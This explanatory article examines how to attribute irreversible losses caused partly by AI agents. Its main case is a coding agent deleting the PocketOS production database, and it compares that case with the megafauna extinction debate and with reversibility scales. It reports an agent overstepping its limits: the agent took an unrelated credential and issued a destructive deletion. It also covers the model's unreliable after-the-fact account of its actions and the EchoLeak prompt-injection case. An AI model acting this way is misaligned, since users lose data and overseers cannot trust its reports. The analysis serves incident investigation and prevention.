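# Attributing irreversible harms when an AI agent is one of several causes

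## The problem and the extinction debate that illuminates it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands or calling web services. When an agent is involved in a serious loss, other things have usually gone wrong too. Somebody gave the agent its permissions, another company built the service it called, and somebody else may have arranged the backups. Attribution means stating, with evidence, which causes produced the loss and how much each contributed. It matters most for irreversible harms, because all anyone can do after one is prevent the next. A harm is irreversible if nobody involved can undo it with the means, authority and time available.

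### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. News outlets reported the story within days but got several details wrong, so the best sources are the founder's post and statements from Railway, the company that hosted the data.

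According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which founder Jer Crane posted on X the next day, the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch (login details that did not agree), searched for an access token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway and did not know that it also allowed deleting data. The agent used it to send Railway's programming interface (API) a single request to delete a storage volume, roughly equivalent to a disk, and Railway's system complied without a confirmation step. The volume held the production database, and Railway stored the backups in the same volume, so both were deleted in nine seconds. Crane resorted to a three-month-old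 copy and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people were arriving to collect their rental cars.

Railway's account gives the same sequence of events. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog, Abdelwahab added that a person who deleted the same volume through Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. The older API route that the agent used had no such delay. A reply in a Railway forum thread started by sungkhum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, gives the same explanation. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab listed narrower tokens, confined to one workspace or one project, but conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make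 the right choice obvious. Crane's version implies that Railway never built a necessary feature, while Abdelwahab's implies that part of the trouble lies in a choice somebody at PocketOS made on a confusing screen. Neither of them published the record of the token's creation, which would help settle this.

Railway did recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduced Crane's message announcing the restoration and described it as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back. Railway keeps separate off-site copies against disasters, and according to Abdelwahab the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the company's interface. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for ABC News, quoted Crane as saying that the restoration took 30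 minutes, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed it. Those 30 minutes ran from when the two men made contact, and about two days passed between deletion and recovery. It is unclear when they made contact, because Crane's first post quotes a reply from Cooper to his original alert but complains further down that Cooper had not responded publicly. Still, the customer and the supplier agree on the outcome despite having just quarrelled in public, and outside evidence is seldom firmer than that. The ruined Saturday was an irreversible loss, but the database was not, though Crane had good reason to treat it as one for two days.

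Some of the errors in the press would have sent an investigator to the wrong company. Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* (2026) said that Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib's report described Cursor as Railway's product. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), carries an AI-generated summary that reports "significant data loss", which the recovery made out of date. Accounts of the volume also differ. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an IBM article that draws on an interview with Crane, said that the volume's name was identical in staging and production. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, understood this to mean that staging and production shared one volume. If there were two volumes with the same name, an agent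 or a person could pick the wrong one. If there was only one, even a deletion that Crane had approved for staging would have destroyed the live data.

The same sources also differ on what to blame. The OECD entry attributes the harm to the agent's autonomous decision. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026), a machine-generated label gives "AI" as the main cause, although the entry lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as developers and PocketOS and Crane as deployers. In a legal blog post, *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, Priebe (2026) drew a lesson about governance and controls. Crane called it a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a backup failure, while many of the Hacker News readers blamed Crane. In a statement to ABC, Cooper cited a rogue customer AI, an all-powerful token and an outdated Railway endpoint. Most of these writers point to something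 that was present that Friday, but they disagree about how much each factor mattered, and few offer a way to test it. Cursor and Anthropic might have supplied one, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it reported the recovery.

### What an investigator is asking

An agent like this one has two main parts. The model, here Claude Opus 4.6, produces text, including requests to use tools. A tool is any function that lets the model act outside the conversation, such as a command line or a file editor. The harness, here Cursor, is the program that carries out those requests and applies the checks on them. The model can't delete anything unless the harness passes its request along. A candidate cause is a factor that might have contributed but that nobody has yet tested, and "the agent did it" covers at least two of them, what the model requested and what the harness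 allowed.

A log is the time-stamped record that a harness, or a service such as Railway, keeps of requests and their results. Crane's post contains the delete command but no full log of the run. It also contains the model's reply when he asked afterwards why it had deleted the volume, which he presented as a confession. In the reply, the model listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be a fair description of what went wrong, but the model produced it after the event, in answer to a pointed question, so it is not a record of what led to the request, however plausible it sounds. Some of the Hacker News readers objected to the word "confession" for much the same reason.

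The deletion was a side effect, a change an agent makes to the world that its task did not call for. The usual first check of whether it caused the loss is the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the loss would not have happened without it. If the agent had never sent the request, the database would have survived the afternoon. If the token had worked only for web domains, Railway's system would have refused the request, unless the agent found another token. If the API had had the dashboard's 48-hour delay, Crane, who told Aquino that he was watching from his computer as it happened, would have undone the deletion. All three factors pass the test, but it cannot rank them. It can show that the agent was a cause, which hardly anyone disputes, but it cannot measure the agent's share.

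Each of those answers rests on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one cause had been absent or different. Some are easy to judge. For example, a delayed deletion leaves the data in place no matter who sends the request. It is much harder to judge whether the confirmation step that Crane found missing would have helped. One Hacker News reader argued that the agent would simply have answered yes to any "are you sure?", and another replied that nobody knows, because a warning might have made it stop and reconsider. Nothing in the public record settles the question. Crane's proposal avoids this difficulty by requiring a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent to a person by text message or email. The answer then depends on what the person does, and much less on how the model reacts to a warning.

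Explaining what caused this loss is different from explaining what causes such losses in general. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on the blog of the database company Prisma, Madden (2026) reviewed several similar disasters, including one in which an agent dropped 87 tables, and concluded that they were failures of tools more than of agents. Crane also generalized, listing earlier incidents with Cursor and finding a clear pattern in them. Because both lists contain only disasters, they can't show how much an over-powerful token raises the risk. Measuring that would also require counting the agents that held such tokens and deleted nothing.

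Even a well-supported general claim may not explain a particular case. Smoking causes lung cancer, but a particular smoker's tumour can have another cause. Loose access tokens might be the leading cause of deletions by agents, yet have made no difference in an incident where the user typed in the administrator's password. Finding the cause of one incident requires the details of that incident, while supporting a general claim requires many incidents and something to compare them against. An investigator who has only one of these kinds of evidence should say which.

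### The disappearance of the large animals

Palaeontologists, archaeologists and ecologists have long studied a loss with the same structure. Over roughly the last 50,000 years, in the late Quaternary period, most of the world's largest land animals died out. These animals are called megafauna, a term that commonly covers animals of about 45 kg or more. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, counted 57 species of plant-eating mammals that weighed a tonne or more, of which 11 survived to the year 1000. The survivors are elephants, rhinoceroses, the common hippopotamus, the giraffe and two kinds of wild cattle. Mammoths, mastodons, giant ground sloths and *Diprotodon*, a giant marsupial of Australia, died out, as did predators such as the sabre-toothed cats. Very few species of small animals or plants went extinct.

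The losses were heavy on some continents and moderate on others. The counts below come from Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* and are of genera (groups of closely related species). The percentages are calculated from those counts.

| Continent | Surviving genera | Extinct genera | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 38 | 10 | 21% |
| Eurasia | 17 | 9 | 35% |
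| North America | 13 | 34 | 72% |
| South America | 10 | 50 | 83% |
| Australia | 2 | 14 | 88% |

The timing also varied. Svenning and colleagues place most of the Australian extinctions between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. Those in the Americas began about 20,000 to 15,000 years ago and continued in places until 7,000 to 5,000 years ago, while Eurasia lost different animals in different regions across that whole span. Island extinctions tended to come later. Madagascar's large animals disappeared about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand's about 600 years ago.

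Naturalists began proposing causes of extinction almost as soon as they accepted that a species could vanish. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (Stewart et al., 2025) traces the argument back to the decades around 1800, when some writers favoured the Biblical flood and others blamed hunting. In the 1830s, naturalists also proposed sudden glaciation and slower changes of climate. By the end of the nineteenth century the debate had stalled because nobody could date the remains well enough to test one idea against another. Radiocarbon dating, introduced around 1950, revived it.

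In 1966 the American palaeontologist Paul Martin used the new dates to propose the overkill hypothesis, that human hunting drove most of these extinctions. He first applied it to North America, where, according to Nautilus' *What Happened to Ancient Megafauna*, migrating humans hunted the large animals to extinction. He later extended it to other continents and to islands. Its central claim is that many large species disappeared soon after people with specialised weapons spread into new lands.

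The climate account attributes the extinctions to habitat loss. As ice sheets grew and shrank, and temperatures at times changed abruptly, grassland gave way to forest or forest to grassland, droughts lengthened and wetlands spread. Animals that depended on the old vegetation ran out of places to live. On this view, people may have been present but contributed little to the extinctions.

Supporters of the combined account disagree about how the two causes worked together. Some hold that human pressure amplified a stress that climate had already imposed. Others think that people killed off populations that would have died out anyway. In *Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline*, Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues (2026) modelled the first kind of sequence, in which harsh conditions at the height of the last ice age made the animals vulnerable to decline and the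 spread of modern humans then drove them to extinction. The combined account is therefore more than a compromise between the other two positions, because it makes a claim about how the causes interact that needs its own evidence.

The dispute continues. Michigan Public (2025) reported on a study of hundreds of ancient and modern kangaroo teeth, from which the palaeontologist Sam Arman and colleagues concluded that the arrival of people played a larger role than climate in Australia. Larisa DeSantis, a palaeontologist who was not involved, objected that evidence from one point in time was not enough to rule out climate. Svenning and colleagues see little support for any major influence of climate. By contrast, a 2021 study of North America found that declines there followed climate rather than human population growth. The accompanying essay, *Did climate change drive the extinction of North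 America's megafauna?*, ends with a call for more reliable records and better ways of interpreting them.

### How the researchers divide

Stewart and colleagues tried to measure the disagreement. They searched two databases for papers on the extinctions and trained three analysts on shared samples until all three picked the same papers. The analysts then answered ten fixed questions about each paper, including what main cause it proposed. Of 360 papers published between 1959 and 2024, 82 named humans as the main cause, 82 named climate, and 71 named a mixture of the two. About a third named no main cause, and a few considered something from space, such as a comet.

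The tie between humans and climate invites a misreading. A count of papers measures what researchers have published, and it does not give the odds that each explanation is true. The papers are not independent of one another either, since the review found that a fairly small number of co-author groups shapes much of the debate. The balance has also moved. Climate explanations peaked at 44% of papers in 2010–2014 and have since fallen to 28%, while mixed explanations rose from 19% to 35% and human ones stayed near 38%. (These shares add up to about 100%, so they evidently leave out the papers without a main cause.)

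The same caution applies to press coverage of an agent incident. The AI Incident Database lists three news reports on the PocketOS case, but at least two of them retell Crane's post, so they are not three independent accounts.

The way the answers vary with the scope of the question is more useful than the totals. Studies of the whole world overwhelmingly favour humans as the cause, as do nearly all studies of islands. Studies of Eurasia and the Arctic mostly favour climate, and those of Australia and the Americas split about evenly. Some of this variation must reflect real differences between places, and some must reflect the researchers' training. But we would also expect it if global studies were answering the general question and regional studies the particular one. Svenning and colleagues hold that an explanation is tenable only if it extends to the extinctions as a whole. That is a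 sensible requirement for a theory of the worldwide pattern, but a poor guide to the fate of a single species, which may have had a local cause. An investigator who applied the rule to software would end up attributing every deletion to whatever caused most of them.

### What carries over, and what does not

The extinction debate is useful here only for what it shows about method. Researchers who study mammoth extinction have had to argue about causes under conditions that an incident investigator will recognise, and they have done so long enough to expose many of the ways such arguments fail.

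Researchers can't rerun the end of the ice age without hunters to see whether the mammoths survive. The fossil record also has many gaps. In Australia, according to Stewart and colleagues, the latest known remains of some species date from well before the supposed window of extinction, and other species have no direct dates at all. The possible causes are also entangled, meaning that they occur together or strengthen each other, so their effects are hard to separate. People were spreading across the world while the climate kept changing. Svenning and colleagues point out that because the climate was always changing, anyone who looks at a single region over a short enough period can easily find a climatic shift to match an extinction. Similarly, most software systems have had an update, a change of permissions or a hurried user in the week before a failure, and an investigator who looks for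 one of these will probably find it.

Extinction researchers have relied on three kinds of evidence that an incident investigator can also seek. They ask in what order things happened, whether more exposure to a cause goes with more of the effect (a dose-response pattern), and what would have happened without that cause.

In some respects, someone investigating an agent is much better placed than someone investigating an extinction. A log can fix the order of events to a fraction of a second, whereas a fossil date may be off by decades or centuries. The investigator can also re-run the agent, at least partly, by restoring it to a saved point, changing one thing and letting it continue. The re-run may not match the original conditions, because a model can respond differently from the same starting point and the services around it change. For example, Railway has changed its API so that every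 deletion waits 48 hours, so the request that emptied the PocketOS volume would no longer do so immediately.

In other respects the palaeontologist has better evidence. An extinction involves millions of deaths, and the late Quaternary extinctions affected many species on several continents at different dates, so researchers have patterns to test. The PocketOS deletion was one request to one volume, and a single event can't show a trend. Any evidence about exposure therefore has to come from other runs and incidents, which may differ from this one in ways that matter.

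Some of the candidate causes at PocketOS are things that were missing: a confirmation step, a narrower token and a delay. An absence can count as a cause only against a baseline, the state or course of events to which the actual outcome is compared, and choosing that baseline involves a judgement about what Railway, Cursor or Crane ought to have provided. Hunting and climate, the candidate causes in the extinction debate, don't raise this problem. Most of what outsiders know about PocketOS also comes from two parties with a stake in the explanation. Crane had contacted his lawyers by the time he posted, and Railway had a product to defend. An investigator with access to both companies should therefore ask for the logs before asking for explanations.

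## Stating the loss and deciding whether it can be undone

Before looking for causes, an investigator should write down who lost what, when the loss began, and what baseline the loss is being compared with. Otherwise, two people can argue about causes while explaining different losses. A recent case from Swedish television shows why the wording matters.

### The deleted television season

In October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition made by the production company Mastiff for the broadcaster TV4. According to Aftonbladet's sources, as summarised in Örn's *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (2026), the production company had given an agent access to the server that held the edited episodes, and the agent deleted the whole project beyond recovery, including many hundreds of days of work. TV4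 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about an AI agent, and Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) called the claim disputed the same day.

TV4 then investigated and, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), found that human error had caused the deletion and that no AI was involved. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed a failed backup and said the raw footage was safe. TV4's account is based on an investigation and a named executive, while Aftonbladet's is based on unnamed sources, so it is doubtful that the agent played a part. But TV4 also has a reputation to protect, and Priestley mentions no server log that would settle what caused the deletion.

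The loss can be described in at least three ways. Mastiff and TV4 lost the edited episodes, apparently for good. They also lost a season that was ready to broadcast, but only temporarily, because editors can cut it again from the footage. And TV4 lost the 22 November premiere reported in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026), which re-editing can't restore now that the launch has moved to 2027. Accounts of the size of the loss also differ. Prada reports weeks of editing, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports months, and Örn reports hundreds of days. All three could be right if the hundreds of days are working days added up over a team.

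### What caused the damage and what made it permanent

The permanent loss resulted from the deletion and the faulty backup together. The deletion removed the episodes from the server, and Tom's Hardware and Priestley both attribute the failure to recover them to the backup. If the backup had worked, Mastiff could have restored the episodes and TV4 could probably have kept its November date. If nobody had deleted anything, the faulty backup would have done no harm that autumn.

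An investigator can therefore reach a finding about permanence while the cause of the deletion is still in dispute. Whether an agent or an editor deleted the files, the failed backup made the loss permanent. A backup can stop working months before anyone needs it, and the person responsible for it may not be the person who deleted the files. At PocketOS, one request deleted both the data and the backups stored beside it, which made it easy to confuse what caused the deletion with what made it permanent. The two questions are worth separating routinely, since a study of 290 reports of file misuse found that 40% of the cases with known recoverability were unrecoverable.

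The same distinction applies to extinctions. The last known woolly mammoths lived on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, until about 4,000 years ago. Whatever killed them, their deaths ended the species only because every other herd had already died out. An explanation of what happened on the island accounts for the final deaths, but not for why there were no mammoths elsewhere to replace them.

### Restoration, compensation and lost options

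Restoration brings back what was lost, while compensation gives the person who lost it something else they will accept in its place. The new cut of *The Challenge Sverige* will be compensation, even if no viewer could tell it from the old one, because the editors' original decisions are gone and somebody has to pay for making them again.

A lost object also differs from a lost option. The edited season was an object, while the November premiere was an option, something TV4 could have done and now can't. An option can be lost even when every object survives. For example, a lawyer who recovers a deleted court filing an hour after the deadline has the document but may have lost the case.

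Whether a loss can be undone depends on how it is described. Muskoxen died out in Siberia a few thousand years ago but survived in Greenland and North America, and in the 1970s Soviet biologists released Canadian and Alaskan animals on the Taymyr Peninsula. The biologists reversed the loss if it is described as the absence of muskoxen from Siberia. If it is described as the loss of the native Siberian population, with its own ancestry, they at best compensated for it. Either way, they could act only because the species was still alive elsewhere, and they would have had no animals to release if it had gone extinct. Similarly, a deleted file can be restored from another copy only if one exists, although the command that deletes the last copy may be identical to the one that deletes a spare.

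### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a scale for sorting an agent's actions by how reversible they are. The paper applies the scale to 536 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services.

| Class | Name | What recovery requires |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent |
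| R1 | Restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing will do: the action disclosed information, destroyed something beyond recovery or had another effect that nobody can recall or make good |

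An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and a tool the system doesn't recognise counts as R4. Changes to access rights and passwords normally fall under R3, even when they look easy to reverse.

Exact restoration (R1) requires that somebody recorded the earlier state in full, that the actor already has the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The last condition is easy to overlook because the evidence for it lies outside the system. Similarly, *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) classes sending an email as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though the only change to the mailbox is an added message.

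Under the authority condition, the class of a loss depends on the actor. The PocketOS data survived in copies that only Railway could restore, so the deletion was R3 for Crane, although it looked like R4 for two days. The class also depends on how the loss is described, as the television season shows. Deleting the edited episodes was R4 because there was no backup. Losing a season ready for broadcast was R3 because people had to edit it again, and missing the premiere was R4. An investigator who records the loss only as "the season" can't assign it a class.

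Waghmare and Sufi designed the scale to decide, before an action, whether an agent should ask permission. After a loss, an investigator can use the same conditions as a checklist to establish whether a complete copy exists, who can restore it, and who has already seen or used the result. Where possible, the investigator should answer these questions by attempting the recovery. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a similar check in *POLAR*, which looks for a sequence of undo steps before letting an agent act and scores the sequence by its weakest step. They describe this sequence as a hypothesis about recovery, not proof that recovery will work.

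### When undoing the damage does more damage

An experiment by Waghmare and Sufi shows how a successful restoration can cause a new loss. They applied an agent's edit to each of four small text files and compared three ways of undoing it. A snapshot restored the whole original file regardless of any later changes. A guarded restore did so only if nobody had changed the file after the agent. A three-way merge compared the original, the agent's version and the current version, and tried to remove only the agent's change.

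When nobody had edited the files since the agent's edit, all three methods restored all four exactly. In the next test, a colleague had edited a different paragraph after the agent's edit. The snapshot restored the original text and erased the colleague's work every time. The guarded restore made no change, which kept the colleague's edit but left the agent's in place. The merge removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When the colleague had changed the same line as the agent, the snapshot again erased the colleague's work, and the other two methods left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

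The same problem appeared in Git, a system that records successive versions of code, and in a small database. In Git, a colleague saved a new version after the agent's, and the standard undo command then removed the colleague's version from the top of the history and left the agent's there. In the database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row somebody had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a check that only compared it with its starting state would have missed the loss.

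A loss can happen in two stages, each caused by a different party. If an agent damages a file at noon and an administrator restores the morning's snapshot at three, the administrator, not the agent, destroyed the work colleagues did between noon and three. The loss statement needs to give a time for each stage, or the loss the administrator caused will be attributed to the agent.

The experiments also show that an action's name doesn't determine its class. In one test, closing a browser tab in Safari lost an unsaved draft that the researchers could not recover, while the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox restored the same draft when the tab was reopened. With a richer text editor, all three browsers lost the draft.

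Waghmare and Sufi admit several limits. They used made-up files on their own machines and tested one change at a time, so the results are weak evidence about simultaneous edits or crashes and no evidence of how often recovery succeeds in real companies. Their check of the labels was also weak, because Sufi was the only reviewer and approved 139 of the 148 ratings in batches, as an AI system had proposed them. Of all the ratings, 75 matched the original labels, 67 put the tool in a less reversible class, and six put it in a more reversible one.

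The paper states that this is not an estimate of accuracy, and it can't be one because the only reviewer was also an author. The disagreements are still informative. The sample included all 31 tools that the original list called exactly restorable, yet the review placed only two tools of any kind in that class. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could carry out the recovery. Both depend on the particular workplace, so a tool's label can't account for them. An investigator can therefore use the definitions with more confidence than the labels.

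### Measuring how many options disappeared

Sorting losses into classes does not measure them. An earlier idea from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards, gives a numerical measure of lost options. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to get agents to finish a task without needless damage, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. The method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward whenever its actions leave fewer states of the world within reach than a baseline would have left.

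A simpler penalty would ask only whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. That treats breaking one vase and breaking a hundred alike, because either makes a full return impossible. Relative reachability looks at every possible state instead:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the actual state at time $t$, $s'_t$ is the baseline state, and $S$ is the set of all states. $R(x; s)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $s$. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can certainly get there eventually and 0 if it never can. The formula takes the drop in reachability for each state, replaces any gain with zero, and averages the results.

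In an invented example, a company has a file and a backup, each of which either exists or doesn't, giving four possible states. The baseline is the state in which both exist. In one step, somebody can delete either copy or both, or restore a missing copy from the surviving one. If both are gone, neither can be restored.

| State to reach | From the baseline | After deleting the file only | After deleting both |
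|---|---|---|---|
| File and backup | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| File only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average loss | – | 0 | 0.75 |

Deleting the file while the backup works scores 0, because every state can still be reached. Deleting both the file and the backup scores 3/4, because three of the four states can no longer be reached. The score for deleting the same file depends on the backup because it measures permanent loss rather than damage.

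The discounted version also counts delay by multiplying reachability by a factor below 1 for each step needed. With a factor of 0.9, deleting only the file scores about 0.05 because restoring it takes a step, while deleting both the file and the backup scores 0.70. Deleting the file makes the "backup only" state easier to reach, but that gain doesn't offset the losses.

These scores don't measure the amount of harm, because the formula gives every state equal weight, and Krakovna and colleagues note that people usually care about some states far more than others. Splitting "file only" into several states, one for each folder the file could be in, would also change the average. In an investigation, the calculation is most useful because it requires the investigator to list what people could do before the event and can't do now.

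### Choosing the baseline

The example so far used the starting state as its baseline, meaning the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues compared this with two other baselines. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

The choice of baseline can reverse a finding. Each of the three invented cases below ends with both copies gone, and the scores compare that final state with each baseline.

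| What happened | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scheduled purge erases both copies while the agent does unrelated work | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent cancels the scheduled purge, as asked, and later deletes both copies | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The agent starts a purge, then waits while it runs | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Comparing the outcome with the starting state attributes the scheduled purge to the agent, which had nothing to do with it. In the second case, the inaction baseline does not count the agent's deletion as a loss, since the purge would have erased the files anyway. This is accurate in that the user is no worse off than if the agent had never run. But the user was relying on the agent to save the files, and might otherwise have saved them by hand. In the third case, the stepwise baseline does not count the purge that the agent started, because by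 the last step the purge was going to happen whatever the agent did.

Krakovna and colleagues saw similar failures when they trained simple agents in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms made of squares. In one room, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry person. With relative reachability and the starting-state baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt because eating the sushi would be irreversible. In another, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of the belt. With the inaction baseline and discounting, it collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, since the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. With the stepwise baseline, the agent did neither. To catch delayed effects, the researchers added a projection, in which they ran the world forward from the actual state and from the baseline state, with the agent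 idle in both, and compared the results. In the third invented case, this method attributes the loss to the moment when the agent started the purge.

The same group later changed its recommendation in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). In their example, an agent must open a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise method penalises opening the door, but once the door is open the broken vase becomes the default, so the agent has no reason to go back and close it. The group therefore recommended running the inaction baseline from the beginning.

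That argument concerns how to train an agent, and an investigator has a different job. The inaction baseline shows what the agent's whole run changed, while the stepwise baseline, with the projection, helps to find the action that changed it. Reporting both takes little extra work, and when their results differ, as they do over the cancelled purge, the difference usually points to something the user was depending on.

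Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash, so almost any other damage looks acceptable by comparison. An agent halfway through moving a company's database has the same problem, because stopping there may leave both the old and new versions unusable.

Later researchers have mostly kept the idea of lost options but changed how they count them. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) treat a side effect as damage to tasks that somebody may want done later. A broken vase, for example, can no longer hold flowers. Another method, attainable utility preservation, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. It arose partly because relative reachability is impractical in large settings, where the number of state pairs to compare grows with the square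 of the number of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reported that a single goal, learned automatically, was enough to discourage side effects in larger simulated worlds. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, used an extended version of attainable utility preservation as one of five parts of a design for agents that accept human correction.

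In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) treated the baseline as an insurance problem and proposed charging for each risky action according to how much worse the losses could be than under a safe default, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email, or logging a proposed deletion instead of carrying it out. An action creates irreversible exposure if it could leave a loss that no later course of action can eliminate. The contract fixes the safe default in advance so that an operator can't pick whichever comparison makes the action look cheapest. An investigator arrives too late to set the baseline before the action, but can still write it down before opening the logs and give the reason for any later change.

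## Listing the candidate causes and reading the direct traces

After recording the loss and its baseline, the investigator can list the candidate causes and note what traces each would have left. This step should also come before reading the logs, because someone who reads them first will probably find a plausible culprit and interpret everything else in light of it. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* criticizes scholars for often championing one hypothesis and engaging too little with the others.

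### A framework for the list

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts a method from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators trace an accident from an individual's mistake back to an organisation's practices. The paper sorts the possible causes of an agent incident into three kinds. The PocketOS column below applies this scheme to that case.

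| Kind of factor | What it covers | Candidate at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the harness | Cursor passed on the delete request |
| Contextual | The task as the user worded it, the tools and their access rights, the information the agent read | The token allowed deletion, and the API deleted at once |
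| Cognitive error | Faults in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The model may have taken the volume to belong only to staging |

System factors stay the same across uses of the agent, while contextual factors are specific to one use. Both can lead to cognitive errors, which are the causes closest to the loss. Ezell and colleagues define these errors by the agent's visible behavior, without assuming that a model thinks as a person does.

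They admit that a factor can belong under two headings, and advise filing it under whichever one best points to a remedy. That works for prevention, but an investigator who wants to know how much each cause contributed should list the factor only once to avoid counting it twice.

The framework also has no obvious place for the PocketOS backups, which had no influence on the agent but made the loss look permanent. Ezell and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive, so an investigator should add whatever ought to have stopped or reversed the damage. The investigator can then check the list against the six routes to harm that Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, derived from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database: systems built to harm, misuse, attacks on the system, AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm that comes simply from using a system in the wrong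 setting. Several can operate at once. If the investigator's list has nothing under attacks or oversight, it may be right, but the investigator should be able to explain why.

Ezell and colleagues then match each kind of factor to the records that could test it.

| Record | What it helps to test |
|---|---|
| Prompts, web pages, emails and files that the model received | Whether the task was unclear or the input misled the agent |
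| Harness logs | Whether the checks ran and what they let through |
| The model's written reasoning, replies and tool requests | All three kinds of factor |
| System documents and change logs | Whether a recent change to the model or harness introduced the fault |
| Tool versions, permissions, states and error messages | Whether the tool worked properly and how much access the agent had |
| Model version and settings | All three kinds of factor, mainly by making a later re-run possible |

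Their worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose private data without the user doing anything. The contextual factor was the attacker's email, and the system factor was a harness that neither caught the instructions nor blocked the disclosure. The cognitive error is uncertain, because Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own, or it may have recognised that they weren't and followed them anyway. These two errors need different fixes, and Microsoft's public notices didn't include the logs and reasoning that might show which one occurred.

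### What each cause should leave behind

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead. On many systems, a tilde stands for the home directory unless the command marks it as an ordinary character, and the agent's command did not.

Suppose an investigator knows only that the log contains a command deleting the home directory. The investigator can draw several candidate causes from Zhong and colleagues' categories of failure, and each should have left a different trace elsewhere in the records.

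| Candidate cause | Trace to expect | Trace that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake in writing the command | An earlier step that names a single file called "~" | A plan to clear the whole directory |
| An ignored instruction | A rule against such deletions in the model's input at that moment | No such rule in the input |
| A lost instruction | A rule in the early input that disappears later in the session | The rule still present when the model made the request |
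| An injected instruction | Text ordering the deletion in something the agent had read | No such text in a complete record of the input |
| A filter that missed the danger | A harness record showing that the filter passed the command | A record that the filter blocked it and the user overrode the block |
| Approval without review | Settings that let commands run without asking | A prompt for this command, with time for the user to read it |

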